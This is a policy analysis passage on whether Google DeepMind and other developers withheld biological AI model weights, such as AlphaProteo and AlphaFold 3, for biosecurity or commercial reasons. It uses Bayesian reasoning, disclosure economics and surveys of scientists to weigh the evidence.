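When Google DeepMind launched AlphaFold 3, Griffin and colleagues wrote that scientists could use "the majority of its capabilities, for free" on the AlphaFold Server. That access is enough for many biologists, and some would find a website easier to use than the model's weights. The company had also helped EMBL-EBI produce free AlphaFold tutorials, which had reached more than 10,000 people. Almost a quarter of those people were in the low- and middle-income countries most affected by neglected tropical diseases and new infections.

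A server is much less useful to people who want to test the model. To show how well Chai-2 predicts the way antibodies attach to their targets, Chai Discovery compared it with a version of AlphaFold 2. The company explained that restrictions on commercial use ruled out a comparison with AlphaFold 3. Academics could have made that comparison, but a competitor has a particularly strong incentive to look for weaknesses.

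If a server met every user's needs, that would show that withholding the weights did little damage, but not why the developer withheld them, since a company can offer both a server and a download. Google DeepMind also cannot point to a server to defend closing AlphaProteo, which it announced without a public one. ByteDance provided a public server for its own binder-design model, as *SeedProteo* (2025) describes.

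### Released weights cannot be recalled

Google DeepMind said it would take a "phased approach" to sharing AlphaProteo because of possible biosecurity risks. The best argument for this approach is that a developer can release a model later but can never take it back. A developer may therefore do better to wait, even if it thinks the model is probably safe.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a model would bring benefits worth 10 units a year for ten years, and that releasing it would have a 5% chance of also causing harm worth 1,000 units.

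| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 100 − (5% × 1,000) = 50 |
| Never release | 0 |
| Wait a year, find out whether the model is dangerous, and release it only if it is safe | 95% × 90 = 85.5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, and release it anyway | 90 − (5% × 1,000) = 40 |

Releasing the model now would do more good than harm on average, but waiting for better information would do even more good. Waiting without learning anything is worse than releasing immediately, because it gives up a year of benefits and leaves the risk unchanged.

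Developers have reason to be unsure about how people will use their weights. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* describes a tool that designs binders with the public weights of AlphaFold 2, a model built only to predict structures. This new use was beneficial. The researchers designed proteins that reduced the binding of human antibodies to a birch allergen and made a toxin from food-poisoning bacteria less harmful to cells. Supporters of open release could fairly say that keeping the weights secret would have prevented this work.

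This defence is weak mainly because it applies only to releases a developer cannot reverse. Google DeepMind could have run AlphaProteo on its own computers, checked who was using it, and shut the service down if problems appeared. Carter and Butchello recommend managed access partly because it helps developers oversee how people use a tool. The risk of an irreversible mistake is a reason not to offer a download, but it does not explain refusing all outside access.

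The calculation also assumes that the developer uses the delay to learn something. Google DeepMind did not say what it wanted to learn about AlphaProteo or what result would lead to the next phase. Irreversibility is a good reason to withhold a new design model's weights for a limited time while the developer tests it, but that reason gets weaker with each year that the developer reports no tests.

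### Explaining the hazard could help misusers

In the AlphaProteo report and announcement, Google DeepMind did not say which biosecurity risk concerned it. A developer can have an honest reason to be vague, even if it may look evasive. If tests show that a model is unexpectedly good at a harmful task, misusers could learn from the published result what to try and which model to steal or rebuild. The developers with the most serious findings might therefore give the vaguest public reasons, and a reviewer who treated vagueness as proof of a pretext would wrongly penalize them for acting responsibly.

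However, a developer can usually name a type of hazard without explaining how to bring it about. Microsoft restricted access to the sensitive details of its DNA screening study, but its *When AI Meets Biology* says that protein design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, such as the plant toxin ricin, that the screening missed.

Google DeepMind has been similarly open on other occasions. Four months before the AlphaProteo announcement, Griffin and seven colleagues explained that experts worried protein design models might help people engineer more harmful or transmissible pathogens and toxins. Zambaldi and colleagues thank four of those eight people for their input on AlphaProteo, and a fifth, Kohli, is an author of both documents. These five knew how to discuss the subject safely in public. Their involvement also makes it more likely that someone at the company did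 consider AlphaProteo's biosecurity risks.

A developer can reasonably keep its test results, the sequences it used and the model's particular strengths confidential, but it should still name the general type of harm and the kind of person it hopes to stop. If naming these publicly would be dangerous, it can tell a trusted outsider in confidence.

### Experts reviewed the decision

Developers also point out that they did not decide alone. Google DeepMind said that outside experts were helping it plan how to share AlphaProteo, and it had also consulted experts about AlphaFold 3. It cited a biosafety review when it denied withholding part of AlphaMissense to hold back competitors. Reviews take time and money, and internal reviewers can examine confidential results that nobody else will see. However, NTI's *Risky Business* says that many developers of biological models have not begun to address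 misuse, whereas the companies behind the leading language models at least have. NTI has developed a screening method for protein design tools, so it has an interest in getting developers to pay more attention to misuse.

Readers cannot infer what reviewers advised from the fact that a review took place. Google DeepMind's assessors found that AlphaFold 3 added no material risk, but the company still withheld the weights. It withheld even more of AlphaProteo, citing biosecurity, but published no assessment. The experts it consulted on AlphaProteo might have recommended complete secrecy, or a hosted service that the company never launched. Because the company consulted experts on both models, the consultation does not establish that it closed either one because of risk.

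An expert review is some evidence that a company's biosecurity concerns are sincere. If experts discussed a model's risks before its launch, the company is less likely to have come up with those concerns afterwards as an excuse for keeping the model closed. The evidence would be stronger if the company said when it consulted the experts and what they concluded.

### The July 2026 bioresilience statement

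In their joint statement, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs do not give biosecurity as a reason for closing IsoDDE or any other biological model. They describe access for trusted partners as a way to help more people prepare for outbreaks, but they do not explain why other people cannot have the same access.

The companies also published a longer update. According to AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026), the safeguards it describes are for Gemini. They include tests of whether Gemini could help someone overcome the obstacles to an attack, training to refuse harmful requests, and software that flags risky activity. The companies warn that general models become more capable in biology when people combine them with specialised biological models. This could be a reason to restrict the specialised models, but in the article's account the companies do not draw that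 conclusion and instead describe new access to them. For example, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory plans to use AlphaFold 3 to help design antibodies against filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola.

In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability without suitable protections, and that this threshold had not yet been reached. She appears to have been talking about general models such as Gemini, so her remark does not mean that the company considers AlphaProteo safe. But it also does not support the idea that a dangerous capability forced the company to close one of its biological models.

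A watermarking project in the statement could eventually provide a more specific defence. The companies said they were adapting a watermarking technology to biology so that DNA suppliers could recognise AI-generated sequences that might be risky. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a family of such watermarks in September. Someone who runs a design model on their own computer could probably turn off the software's watermark, whereas a hosted service could add it to every sequence. This difference would be a clear safety reason to keep the weights private. It would also be a reason to open a hosted service to more people, because the watermark would make their designs easier to trace.

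### Both motives can be real

Zambaldi and colleagues gave both biosecurity and commercial reasons for withholding AlphaProteo's methods. This is probably the most realistic defence, since a large company employs both people who worry about misuse and people who must protect its business. It is also unusually candid, because a company looking for a respectable excuse would have had little reason to mention its commercial interests. Critics therefore cannot accuse Google DeepMind of hiding those interests, though they can complain that it disclosed them on page 14 of a technical report and left them out of the announcement.

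A joint reason is hard to challenge. If a critic shows that the model adds little risk, the company can fall back on its commercial rights, and if the critic argues that it could publish without losing money, it can return to biosecurity. Readers also cannot tell from the sentence whether either motive would have been sufficient alone. The company could have been clearer by giving a separate reason for each component, for example by saying that it withheld the weights for safety and the method to protect its lead over competitors.

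It could also say what will happen when one of the reasons no longer applies. Other developers have made considerable progress since 2024. ByteDance reported that 70% to 80% of SeedProteo's designs worked against two drug targets, and that some bound extremely tightly. *ProteoCraft* (November 2026) described a system that selects its designs partly with ESMFold2, the model Biohub gave away. Its developers tested 35 small binders against PD-L1, a protein that cancer drugs target, and reported a high success rate and very tight binding. AlphaProteo's success rate on the same protein was 15%, but the results are not directly comparable because the laboratories used different tests.

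With tools like these available, both of Google DeepMind's reasons are probably weaker than they were in 2024. The company could help outsiders judge them by reassessing the model and publishing its conclusion. If it found that the added risk was now small but still kept the model closed, only its commercial reason would remain.

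## Weighing the evidence about motive

A reviewer may now have a stated reason for the restriction, a view on whether it fits the hazard, and a comparison with similar models. These often support different explanations, and none shows what the decision-makers were thinking. But the reviewer can still use Bayes' rule, a method for updating beliefs, to work out how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, a guide for researchers who study the causes of individual events, treats a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information. A result of 80% would therefore describe how confident the reviewer should be in an explanation, and would not measure anything inside the company.

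### How Bayes' rule works

The reviewer first lists the possible explanations and gives each a starting probability, called a prior. The reviewer then estimates the likelihood of each piece of evidence under each explanation, which is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the updated probabilities.

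Even striking evidence does not help distinguish between explanations if it would be equally probable under all of them.

The explanations must also exclude one another. "Profit played a part" fails this requirement because it is compatible with almost any account of a company's decision. The counterfactual test from the start of this report gives three explanations that meet it: only biosecurity was sufficient, only commerce was sufficient, or each was sufficient by itself.

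The numbers in the following examples are invented to show the arithmetic. They do not estimate any real developer's motives.

### A bare safety statement

Suppose a developer withholds a model's weights and says only that it did so for safety. A reviewer with no other information gives a prior of one third to each of three explanations: only biosecurity was a sufficient reason, only commerce was, or each was sufficient on its own. A developer for whom biosecurity was sufficient would very probably cite safety, so the reviewer puts the likelihood of that statement at 0.9, whether or not commerce was also sufficient. A developer for whom only commerce was sufficient might also cite safety, sincerely or not, so the reviewer puts that likelihood at 0.6.

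| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the statement | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity alone sufficient | 33.3% | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| Commerce alone sufficient | 33.3% | 0.6 | 25% |
| Both sufficient | 33.3% | 0.9 | 37.5% |

The statement is weak evidence of motive, because almost any developer could make it. It does not help distinguish the first explanation from the third.

With the same numbers, the reviewer would learn more if the developer had not mentioned safety. The likelihoods of not mentioning it are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, so the probability of commerce alone would rise from 33% to 67%. This is why IsoDDE, which Isomorphic Labs announced without giving a safety reason, is easier to judge than AlphaProteo.

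The two results also limit what critics can argue. If a safety statement makes a commercial explanation less probable, its absence must make that explanation more probable, and vice versa. A critic who treats the statement as a cover story and its absence as an admission would infer a commercial motive whatever the developer did, so neither can count as evidence.

### Two stronger pieces of evidence

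In a separate case, a developer also withheld its model's weights. It published its own finding that the model adds no material risk, and later gave academics the weights under a licence that bars commercial use.

A developer that closed a model for biosecurity would rarely publish a finding that undermines that reason. The reviewer therefore gives the finding a likelihood of 0.1 if biosecurity was a sufficient motive, whether or not commerce was too, and 0.6 if only commerce was. The licence treats drug companies more strictly than universities. Its likelihood is 0.1 if only biosecurity was sufficient, because biosecurity gives no reason for that difference, and 0.7 if only commerce was, because a company protecting its sales would probably write such a licence. If both motives were sufficient, the likelihood is 0.4, because the developer might have trusted academics with the weights or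 might have withheld the weights from them too.

| Explanation | Prior | Finding of no material added risk | Non-commercial licence | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity alone sufficient | 33.3% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Commerce alone sufficient | 33.3% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 89% |
| Both sufficient | 33.3% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9% |

The facts resemble those of AlphaFold 3. The Decoder quotes that model's terms, which make the weights available to universities, research institutes, journalism organizations and government bodies. Newsrooms have no biosafety training, so the list fits an effort to exclude competitors much better than an effort to exclude misusers. Google DeepMind stated a commercial motive on launch day, however, so Bayes' rule isn't needed to find one. Because developers can state such a motive openly, a high probability that commerce was the only motive does not show that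 a developer deceived anyone.

Reviewers will disagree about the priors. Someone who trusts the developer might start at 60% for biosecurity alone, 20% for commerce alone and 20% for both, while a sceptic might start at 10%, 70% and 20%. The next table gives the updated probabilities in the same order.

| Reviewer | After the bare safety statement | After the finding and the licence |
|---|---|---|
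| Neutral | 37.5%, 25%, 37.5% | 2%, 89%, 9% |
| Trusting | 64%, 14%, 21% | 6%, 86%, 8% |
| Sceptical | 13%, 61%, 26% | Under 1%, 97%, 3% |

After the bare statement, the trusting and the sceptical reviewer still hold opposite views, close to where they started. After the finding and the licence, all three reviewers agree. If two reviewers of a real case still disagree strongly, they can compare their likelihoods to see whether they read the evidence differently or just began with different opinions of the company.

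The result also depends on which explanations are included. The example omits the possibility that neither motive was enough without the other. If the reviewer adds it, starts all four explanations at 25%, and gives the new one the same likelihoods as "both sufficient", the probability of commerce alone falls from 89% to 82%. Adding other motives, such as finishing laboratory experiments, would lower it further if they fitted the evidence.

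### Evidence with a common cause

A reviewer can multiply the likelihoods of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent once the reviewer assumes a particular explanation. When several pieces come from one cause, multiplying their likelihoods counts that cause several times and makes the reviewer too confident.

AlphaFold 3's bans on commercial use, on training a similar model and on docking could all follow from a single decision to protect Isomorphic Labs' business. Suppose the reviewer starts from equal priors and gives each ban the same likelihoods as the licence above. Counting the bans as one piece of evidence gives a 58% probability that commerce was the only motive. Counting them as three independent pieces raises it to 84%, although the reviewer has learned hardly anything new.

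To avoid this, the reviewer should ask how probable the second rule is given both the explanation and the first rule. A lawyer who has already written a ban on commercial use will probably close its obvious loopholes, whatever the original motive. The second rule is then almost certain under every explanation, so it barely changes how probable each explanation is.

The finding and the licence in the worked example are also not independent evidence, because a developer that has found no material risk is more willing to give academics the weights, whatever its original motive was. If the reviewer allows for this by raising the likelihood of the licence to 0.3 under biosecurity alone and 0.6 under both motives, the probability of commerce alone drops from 89% to 82%. Commerce alone is still the most probable explanation, but the first figure was too high.

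Press coverage creates the same problem. Bryce Johnson's essay on AlphaFold 3 appears in Undark and also, under the title *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, in a version published by ASBMB, a society of biochemists. The two versions share whole paragraphs word for word, so they count as one source rather than two independent ones.

### What a missing risk assessment reveals

The most noticeable evidence is often something the developer has not published. Google DeepMind cited biosecurity when it withheld AlphaProteo but published no assessment of the risk, and a critic might assume that any assessment was unfavourable. Economists have studied when such a conclusion is justified, mostly by looking at sellers who know more about a product than their customers do.

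Just as evidence of poor quality is bad news for a seller, an assessment that found little added risk would be bad news for a developer that has closed a model and cited biosecurity, because it would undermine the developer's stated reason for closing the model.

#### When disclosure is free and checkable

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers expect buyers to reason this way, so each does best by stating the true number. The argument works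 even if there is only one seller, so it is relevant to a developer whose model has no close rival.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold any of his data about a product but cannot falsify it. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable data.

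By this reasoning, a missing risk assessment supports the critic, because a developer would have published an assessment that justified closing the model.

But this reasoning holds only if publishing is free, readers can check what they are told, and they know that the developer has an assessment. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, lists several further assumptions and reports that full voluntary disclosure often does not happen in real markets.

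#### When disclosure helps rivals

The accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies may withhold even fairly good news if publishing it is costly. Zhu's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2015), a set of lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, attributes this result to the cost of publishing. Publishing can be costly because competitors learn something useful. They could learn from a biosecurity assessment which tasks an AI model does well, where it fails and how its developer tested it.

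Suppose that assessments are scored from 0 to 100 for how strongly they support withholding a model, that all scores are equally common, and that publishing an assessment harms a developer as much as losing 30 points would. Developers then publish only if they score above 60, and readers who understand this will assume that a silent developer scored 30 on average. At a score of exactly 60, publishing is worth 60 − 30 = 30, the same as staying silent. If the harm were equal to only 10 points, the cut-off would be 20.

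In this example, a developer with a score of 55 has a fairly good biosecurity reason for closing its model but keeps the assessment private. A critic who applied Grossman's rule would wrongly put the score at zero.

Biosecurity is another reason not to publish an assessment, because alarming results could help people misuse the model. The strongest reasons for closing a model are therefore also the riskiest to publish, so a reviewer can infer even less about motive from a missing assessment.

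#### When outsiders cannot tell what the developer knows

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold even information whose disclosure would not affect their company's earnings. One answer is that outsiders do not know whether a manager has the information, so a manager with bad news can stay quiet and pass for one who has no news.

The table applies this to 100 developers that have closed their models. Scores are spread evenly as before, publishing is free, and developers that have assessments publish them whenever doing so makes the developer look better than staying silent would.

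| Developers with an assessment | Score needed to publish | Silent because they have no assessment | Silent because the assessment is weak | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 44 | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| 75 | 33 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 96 | 17 | 4 | 16 | 80% |

A developer's silence about risk is therefore much more suspicious in a field where nearly everyone assesses it. Biological AI was not such a field in 2024. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), an article calling for government oversight, argued that developers of biological models lack expertise in biosecurity risks and have no standard way to evaluate them. If a typical university group or start-up published no assessment, it probably never made one. A developer that cites biosecurity can fairly be criticized for that, but failing to assess risk is different from concealment.

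Occasionally a developer later reveals that it already had an assessment. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* describes managers who stay silent until investors learn bad news from another source, and then reveal that things are less bad than investors feared. If a developer responded to an outside study by producing an assessment dated two years earlier, a reviewer would know that the developer had chosen not to publish the assessment sooner.

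#### Applying the models to AlphaProteo

Google DeepMind is an unusual developer. It consulted experts about AlphaProteo and had already assessed AlphaFold 3. Its July 2026 statement with Isomorphic Labs describes a four-step process of threat modelling, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring. These facts give some reason to think that an assessment of AlphaProteo exists, although the statement names only Gemini as an example.

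Concern about helping rivals could explain why the company did not publish detailed test results. It is a weaker explanation for the absence of even a short conclusion, because Griffin and colleagues gave one for AlphaFold 3 without revealing any test results. A short conclusion about risk is easy to publish but hard to check. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can. A one-line verdict on risk is closer to the boast. The results that would let readers check it are the ones that could help competitors and misusers, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the weights are private.

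Dranove and Jin's review suggests two more explanations. A seller may withhold a good result to avoid having to report a worse one later. Google DeepMind has already faced a version of this problem. It published an assessment for AlphaFold 3, which is partly why people notice that it did not publish one for AlphaProteo. A company may also avoid finding out what it would have to disclose, as when a drug maker limits its studies of side effects. An AI developer that did this could truthfully say it had no assessment to publish.

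Because a missing assessment has so many possible explanations, a reviewer should give it similar likelihoods under each motive. If the likelihood is 0.85 under commerce alone and 0.7 under each of the other two motives, a reviewer who starts with equal priors should raise the probability of commerce alone only from 33% to 38%. That probability should be higher if the reviewer has good evidence that an assessment exists and that a summary would be harmless.

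People often fail to treat silence as a sign of bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many of the others were not sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of a developer's announcement rarely get such feedback, because unpublished assessments seldom become public. Scientists who already distrust a company may make the opposite mistake and assume the worst, even when disclosure would have had significant drawbacks.

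### Common errors

Whether a model is hazardous depends on what people could do with it, not on why a company withheld it. Even if Google DeepMind withheld AlphaMissense's weights only to hold back competitors, the weights might still help someone alter a pathogen. The most serious mistake is to treat a profit motive as proof that a model is safe, because an editor who did so might press a company to publish something dangerous. Nor does a model's danger prove that a company closed it for safety, since the company could have done so purely for money.

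Some critics count a developer's drug business twice as evidence of a commercial motive. They start out suspicious because the developer sells drugs, then cite those sales as confirmation. If the drug business has already raised the prior probability of a commercial motive, it cannot raise the probability again.

Some people infer a developer's motive for closing one model from its motive for closing another. Google DeepMind cited safety for AlphaMissense, commercial reasons for AlphaFold 3, and both for AlphaProteo. Its record is a reasonable starting point for judging why it closes its next model, but evidence about that model's release should count for more.

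People on both sides can also rely on an outdated assessment. In 2024, Griffin and colleagues wrote that people need scientific expertise to use specialised biological models effectively. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that combining AI agents with such tools may create abilities that tests of either one alone would miss, and may make misuse possible for more people. The 2024 assessment is still good evidence of what Google DeepMind believed when it launched AlphaFold 3, but weaker evidence of how much risk releasing the weights would add today.

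Reviewers can spend a long time on motive when their decision does not depend on it. An editor deciding whether to let authors withhold model weights mainly needs to know whether the weights are dangerous and whether withholding them would help. If both are true, withholding them is justified even if the authors are 89% likely to have acted for profit. If the weights add no risk, biosecurity does not justify withholding them, even if the authors sincerely believe it does.

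## What the suspicion does to trust in safety claims

An editor can often decide a case without determining the developer's motive, but suspicion about motives can make scientists less willing to believe the next developer who cites biosecurity. Some protein designers openly say they have this suspicion. It is much less clear whether the suspicion has reduced their trust over time or led developers to use fewer safeguards.

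### How listeners discount a safety claim

A developer's unsupported statement that it closed a model for safety is already weak evidence that the model is hazardous, and it gets weaker as more developers of harmless models say the same. Suppose developers close 100 models, of which 20 are hazardous, and the developers of all 20 cite safety. The other 80 are harmless, and their developers closed them to make money. If some of those developers also cite safety, listeners who can't check the claims have to treat them all alike.

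| Developers of harmless models who cite safety | Total safety claims | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 80 | 100 | 20% |

The developers of the 20 hazardous models behave the same way in every row, but listeners believe them less with each one. If an editor lets authors withhold weights only when a hazard is at least 40% likely, these developers could withhold theirs in the first two rows but not in the last two. A developer who cites safety for a harmless model gains an excuse, while most of the harm falls on others, so nobody has much reason to avoid making the claim.

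Listeners rarely know how many safety claims are false, and if they guess too high, they will disbelieve honest developers even when pretexts are rare. Something similar may happen in advertising. Koslow argues in *Can the truth hurt?* that consumers who feel surrounded by persuasion may challenge honest claims in self-defence, even without a rational reason.

In the last row, a safety claim carries no information, so listeners should stay at the 20% they would have assumed if the developer had said nothing. They should go lower, treating the claim as a sign that the model is harmless, only if developers of harmless models cite safety more often than developers of hazardous ones. That could happen if developers with a real hazard stopped mentioning it. A company that expects nobody to believe its safety reason might give only a commercial one, which few people would doubt. The model would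 stay closed, but other laboratories building similar models would not be warned about the hazard.

### What protein designers and virologists have said

The most direct evidence of suspicion comes from Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop or use protein design software. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, asked for comments on the safety of biological and chemical models. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) reported that some researchers were concerned that developers had used biosecurity claims as a "pretext" for withholding models to advance a commercial interest.

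Curtis and colleagues gave the example of AlphaMissense, whose weights Google DeepMind withheld. Some researchers doubted that safety was the only reason, which is a milder charge than pretext because it allows that safety was one of the reasons. Curtis and colleagues also wrote that the promise to release AlphaFold 3's weights, which followed an open letter, raised questions about the original justification for withholding them. But that justification had been commercial, so the promise could not show that a biosecurity claim was false. Suspicion seems to have spread from AlphaMissense to AlphaFold 3, even though Google DeepMind had not cited safety as its reason for withholding AlphaFold 3's weights.

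Curtis and colleagues also ran a short anonymous survey, which they shared by QR code at a Rosetta Commons conference in Denmark in mid-November 2024 and later in the consortium's online chat. Most of the 51 people who answered a question about past limits on access to protein design tools indicated that the safety or security reasons given had not been credible. But opinions varied widely among the 54 people who answered whether such limits are sometimes justified. About half of the respondents had come across at least one publication whose safety or security implications concerned them. At least some of these scientists, then, disbelieved past justifications without rejecting restrictions in principle.

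The survey does not show why respondents found the justifications unconvincing. Some may have suspected a commercial motive, and others may have thought the tools were harmless. The sample was small and self-selected, and most respondents were from Europe. Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3's code at about the time of the conference, so respondents may have been thinking of that dispute.

Samuel Curtis, who ran the survey, had little obvious reason to exaggerate doubts about biosecurity. He held a biosecurity fellowship, and according to Rosetta Commons (2025), the money came from the consortium's licensing fund and from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. But his co-author Bryce Johnson also wrote the Undark essay criticising the release of AlphaFold 3, so the essay and the comment are not fully independent evidence of what scientists think.

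#### Doubt about the risk itself

Other scientists question whether the hazard exists, whatever a company's motives are. Walsh and Gronvall (2025), in *Virologist Opinions*, analysed interviews with 20 researchers, 19 of them academic virologists, from May to July 2024. A common view was that nature is better than anyone at making pathogens more dangerous. Scientists cannot routinely do this, so the interviewees saw little reason to expect that AI could. They also had trouble explaining why an attacker would use AI when deadly pathogens already exist.

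Most interviewees said they would need laboratory results before they believed a model could design a new pathogen. Many expected their opinions to change as AI improved. The interviews took place before other researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write working bacteriophage genomes.

A company could therefore convince the protein designers that it was sincere without convincing these virologists that its model was dangerous. The evidence the virologists want is also hard to provide. James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience told the National Academies workshop that researchers cannot make suspect proteins in a laboratory to see whether they are "excellent weapons".

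Diggans, who had worked with Microsoft on the DNA screening study, said reviewers disagreed about what was safe to publish because they tolerated different amounts of risk. The most cautious could have an outsized influence, because information was removed until every reviewer was satisfied. A reader who saw only the shortened paper might suspect the companies of protecting their business, even though the cuts came from the most cautious reviewers.

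#### Objections to the cost of restrictions

Some recent objections would apply even if every developer were sincere. At the same workshop, Anthony Gitter argued that openness should be the default, with controlled access only for very specific needs. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails*, a summary of a 2026 Nature feature, reports that some experts want strict gatekeeping, while others warn that badly designed safeguards could slow research, particularly in poorly funded laboratories that rely on open software to study and counter disease.

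Supporters of user checks have mostly answered the objection about inconvenience. *Know your scientist*, a 2026 proposal for such checks, argues that researchers already need approval for laboratory work and grants, so a single access request through their institution would add little work. This is a good answer to a busy scientist, but it may not persuade one who thinks the checks exist to protect a company's sales, because that scientist objects to the purpose of the checks.

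All of this shows that some scientists distrust safety claims, but not that they trusted such claims more in the past. No study seems to have measured such a loss of trust. Researchers could survey the same group repeatedly, or show scientists identical safety claims from developers with different commercial interests.

### Experiments on stated motives

Marketing researchers have tested how people react when a company's good deed also helps its business. *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) describes an experiment by Mark Forehand of the University of Washington and Sonya Grier of Stanford University. They gave 160 students descriptions of social programmes at unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. In one description, a software company paid its employees to teach computer skills. Some students read only that the company hoped to help solve a social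 problem. Others read that it also hoped to expand the market for its software.

The students then said why they thought the company had started the programme, and rated the company on a seven-point scale for qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity. The effect of admitting self-interest depended on whether the students could already see it.

| | Company admitted that it would benefit | Company mentioned only the public benefit |
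|---|---|---|
| Self-interest was already apparent | Ratings did not appear to suffer | Lower ratings |
| Students had not noticed any self-interest | Lower ratings | Higher ratings |

Forehand and Grier concluded that people don't mind a company benefiting from a good deed as much as they mind "the perception that the firm is being deceptive about the benefits it receives".

Many scientists know that Google DeepMind has a drug-discovery spin-off, so its commercial interest is already clear to them. If they react as the students did, the company would keep more of their trust by giving both commercial and biosecurity reasons, as it did in the AlphaProteo report, than by linking only biosecurity to its sharing plans, as it did in the announcement. The bottom row of the table suggests that a university group that quietly plans to start a company might look better if it says nothing about money.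 But once colleagues learn of the plan, the group is in the same position as a company that hid an obvious interest.

Being honest about the reason for a restriction also may not make people accept it. In Undark, Johnson acknowledged that Google DeepMind had cited its own commercial interests for restricting AlphaFold 3, but still criticised the release because the code was missing.

There are several reasons to be careful about applying this experiment to scientists:

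- **What the company did.** The students judged companies that gave something to the public. A developer that withholds a model denies scientists something they want to use, so they may be less forgiving.
- **What the ratings measured.** A scientist could consider a company trustworthy and still think it had overestimated a hazard. The students rated the companies and did not judge a factual claim of that kind.
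- **Who answered.** Scientists can examine some technical claims and discuss them with colleagues, and their own research may depend on access to the model.
- **Reputation.** The companies in the experiment had no names, whereas a scientist reading a statement from Google DeepMind may remember its earlier ones.

Much of the later research building on the experiment also concerns corporate charity and social programmes, so it shares some of these limits. This leaves a reasonable hypothesis about how scientists react, which someone could test fairly cheaply.

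### What misplaced distrust could cost

Distrust is useful when it stops a company from presenting a commercial decision as a public service, but it can do harm when the hazard is real, because many safeguards depend on other people's cooperation. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small start-ups cannot afford to build managed access by themselves. She wanted government funders to help pay for it and journals to align their publication rules with it. Funders and editors who think such systems mainly protect companies will be less willing to help.

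Without that help, secrecy could increase. Curtis and colleagues warned that if a small academic group has to control access to its model but lacks the facilities to do so, the model may become unavailable to everyone. Other scientists might then see another model closed for stated safety reasons and become more suspicious.

Distrust can also make developers less willing to leave data out of training. If scientists dismiss the exclusion as public relations, the developer gets no credit for making its model less useful and may not do it again. Users who regard a restriction as a pretext may feel justified in getting around it, for example by passing the model's weights to a colleague who has not applied for them.

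People may also make the opposite mistake and excuse a hazardous release because it looks generous compared with a company's secrecy. Colleagues who admire a developer for publishing everything may not ask whether it assessed the risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes "strong community pressures" to release the weights of general-purpose models trained on biological and chemical data. Suspicion of companies could add to that pressure, although scientists also want open weights to reproduce results and build on one another's work.

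Nobody can recall released weights, so an editor who doubts a safety claim does better to ask the developer for evidence than to insist on immediate release. The harms on both sides are still predictions, since the surveys and interviews record scientists' opinions and do not document a safeguard that failed because of those opinions.

### How many models have safeguards

Few biological AI models have safeguards, as would be expected if distrust discouraged developers from using them. The most detailed recent count is *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026. It covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and counts safeguards including data exclusion, filters on harmful outputs and restrictions on access. Epoch AI also looked for risk assessments, such as consultations with biosecurity experts before release, and for tests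 of whether a model can do something dangerous.

The total includes the most advanced general language models, such as GPT-5.2, which are not biological AI models in the sense used here. These general models make up over half of the models with safeguards. The counts and the two lower percentages in the last column are estimated from Epoch AI's published figures.

| Practice | All 1,196 models | Without the leading language models |
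|---|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% | 1.4%, about 17 models |
| Risk assessment before release | 2.5% | About 1%, or 12 models |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | 2.3% | About 0.8%, or 9 models |

By contrast, 95% of the leading language models had safeguards. About a third of the biology-specific models with safeguards were trained without dangerous sequences, as Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 were.

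Epoch AI used language models to find papers and extract the information, and researchers checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Checking those entries removes false reports, but the count could still miss safeguards that the language models overlooked or that developers never described in a paper. The count also includes few of the biological models that drug companies build for their own use, and it does not measure whether a safeguard works.

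*Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported a similar result from an earlier version of the database, in which fewer than 3% of more than 360 models had safeguards. The two figures do not show a trend, because the earlier version concentrated on the largest and most important models, while the later one includes many minor ones. Sentinel Bio funded both versions and part of Curtis's fellowship, so much of the evidence on this subject depends on one funder with an interest in biosecurity.

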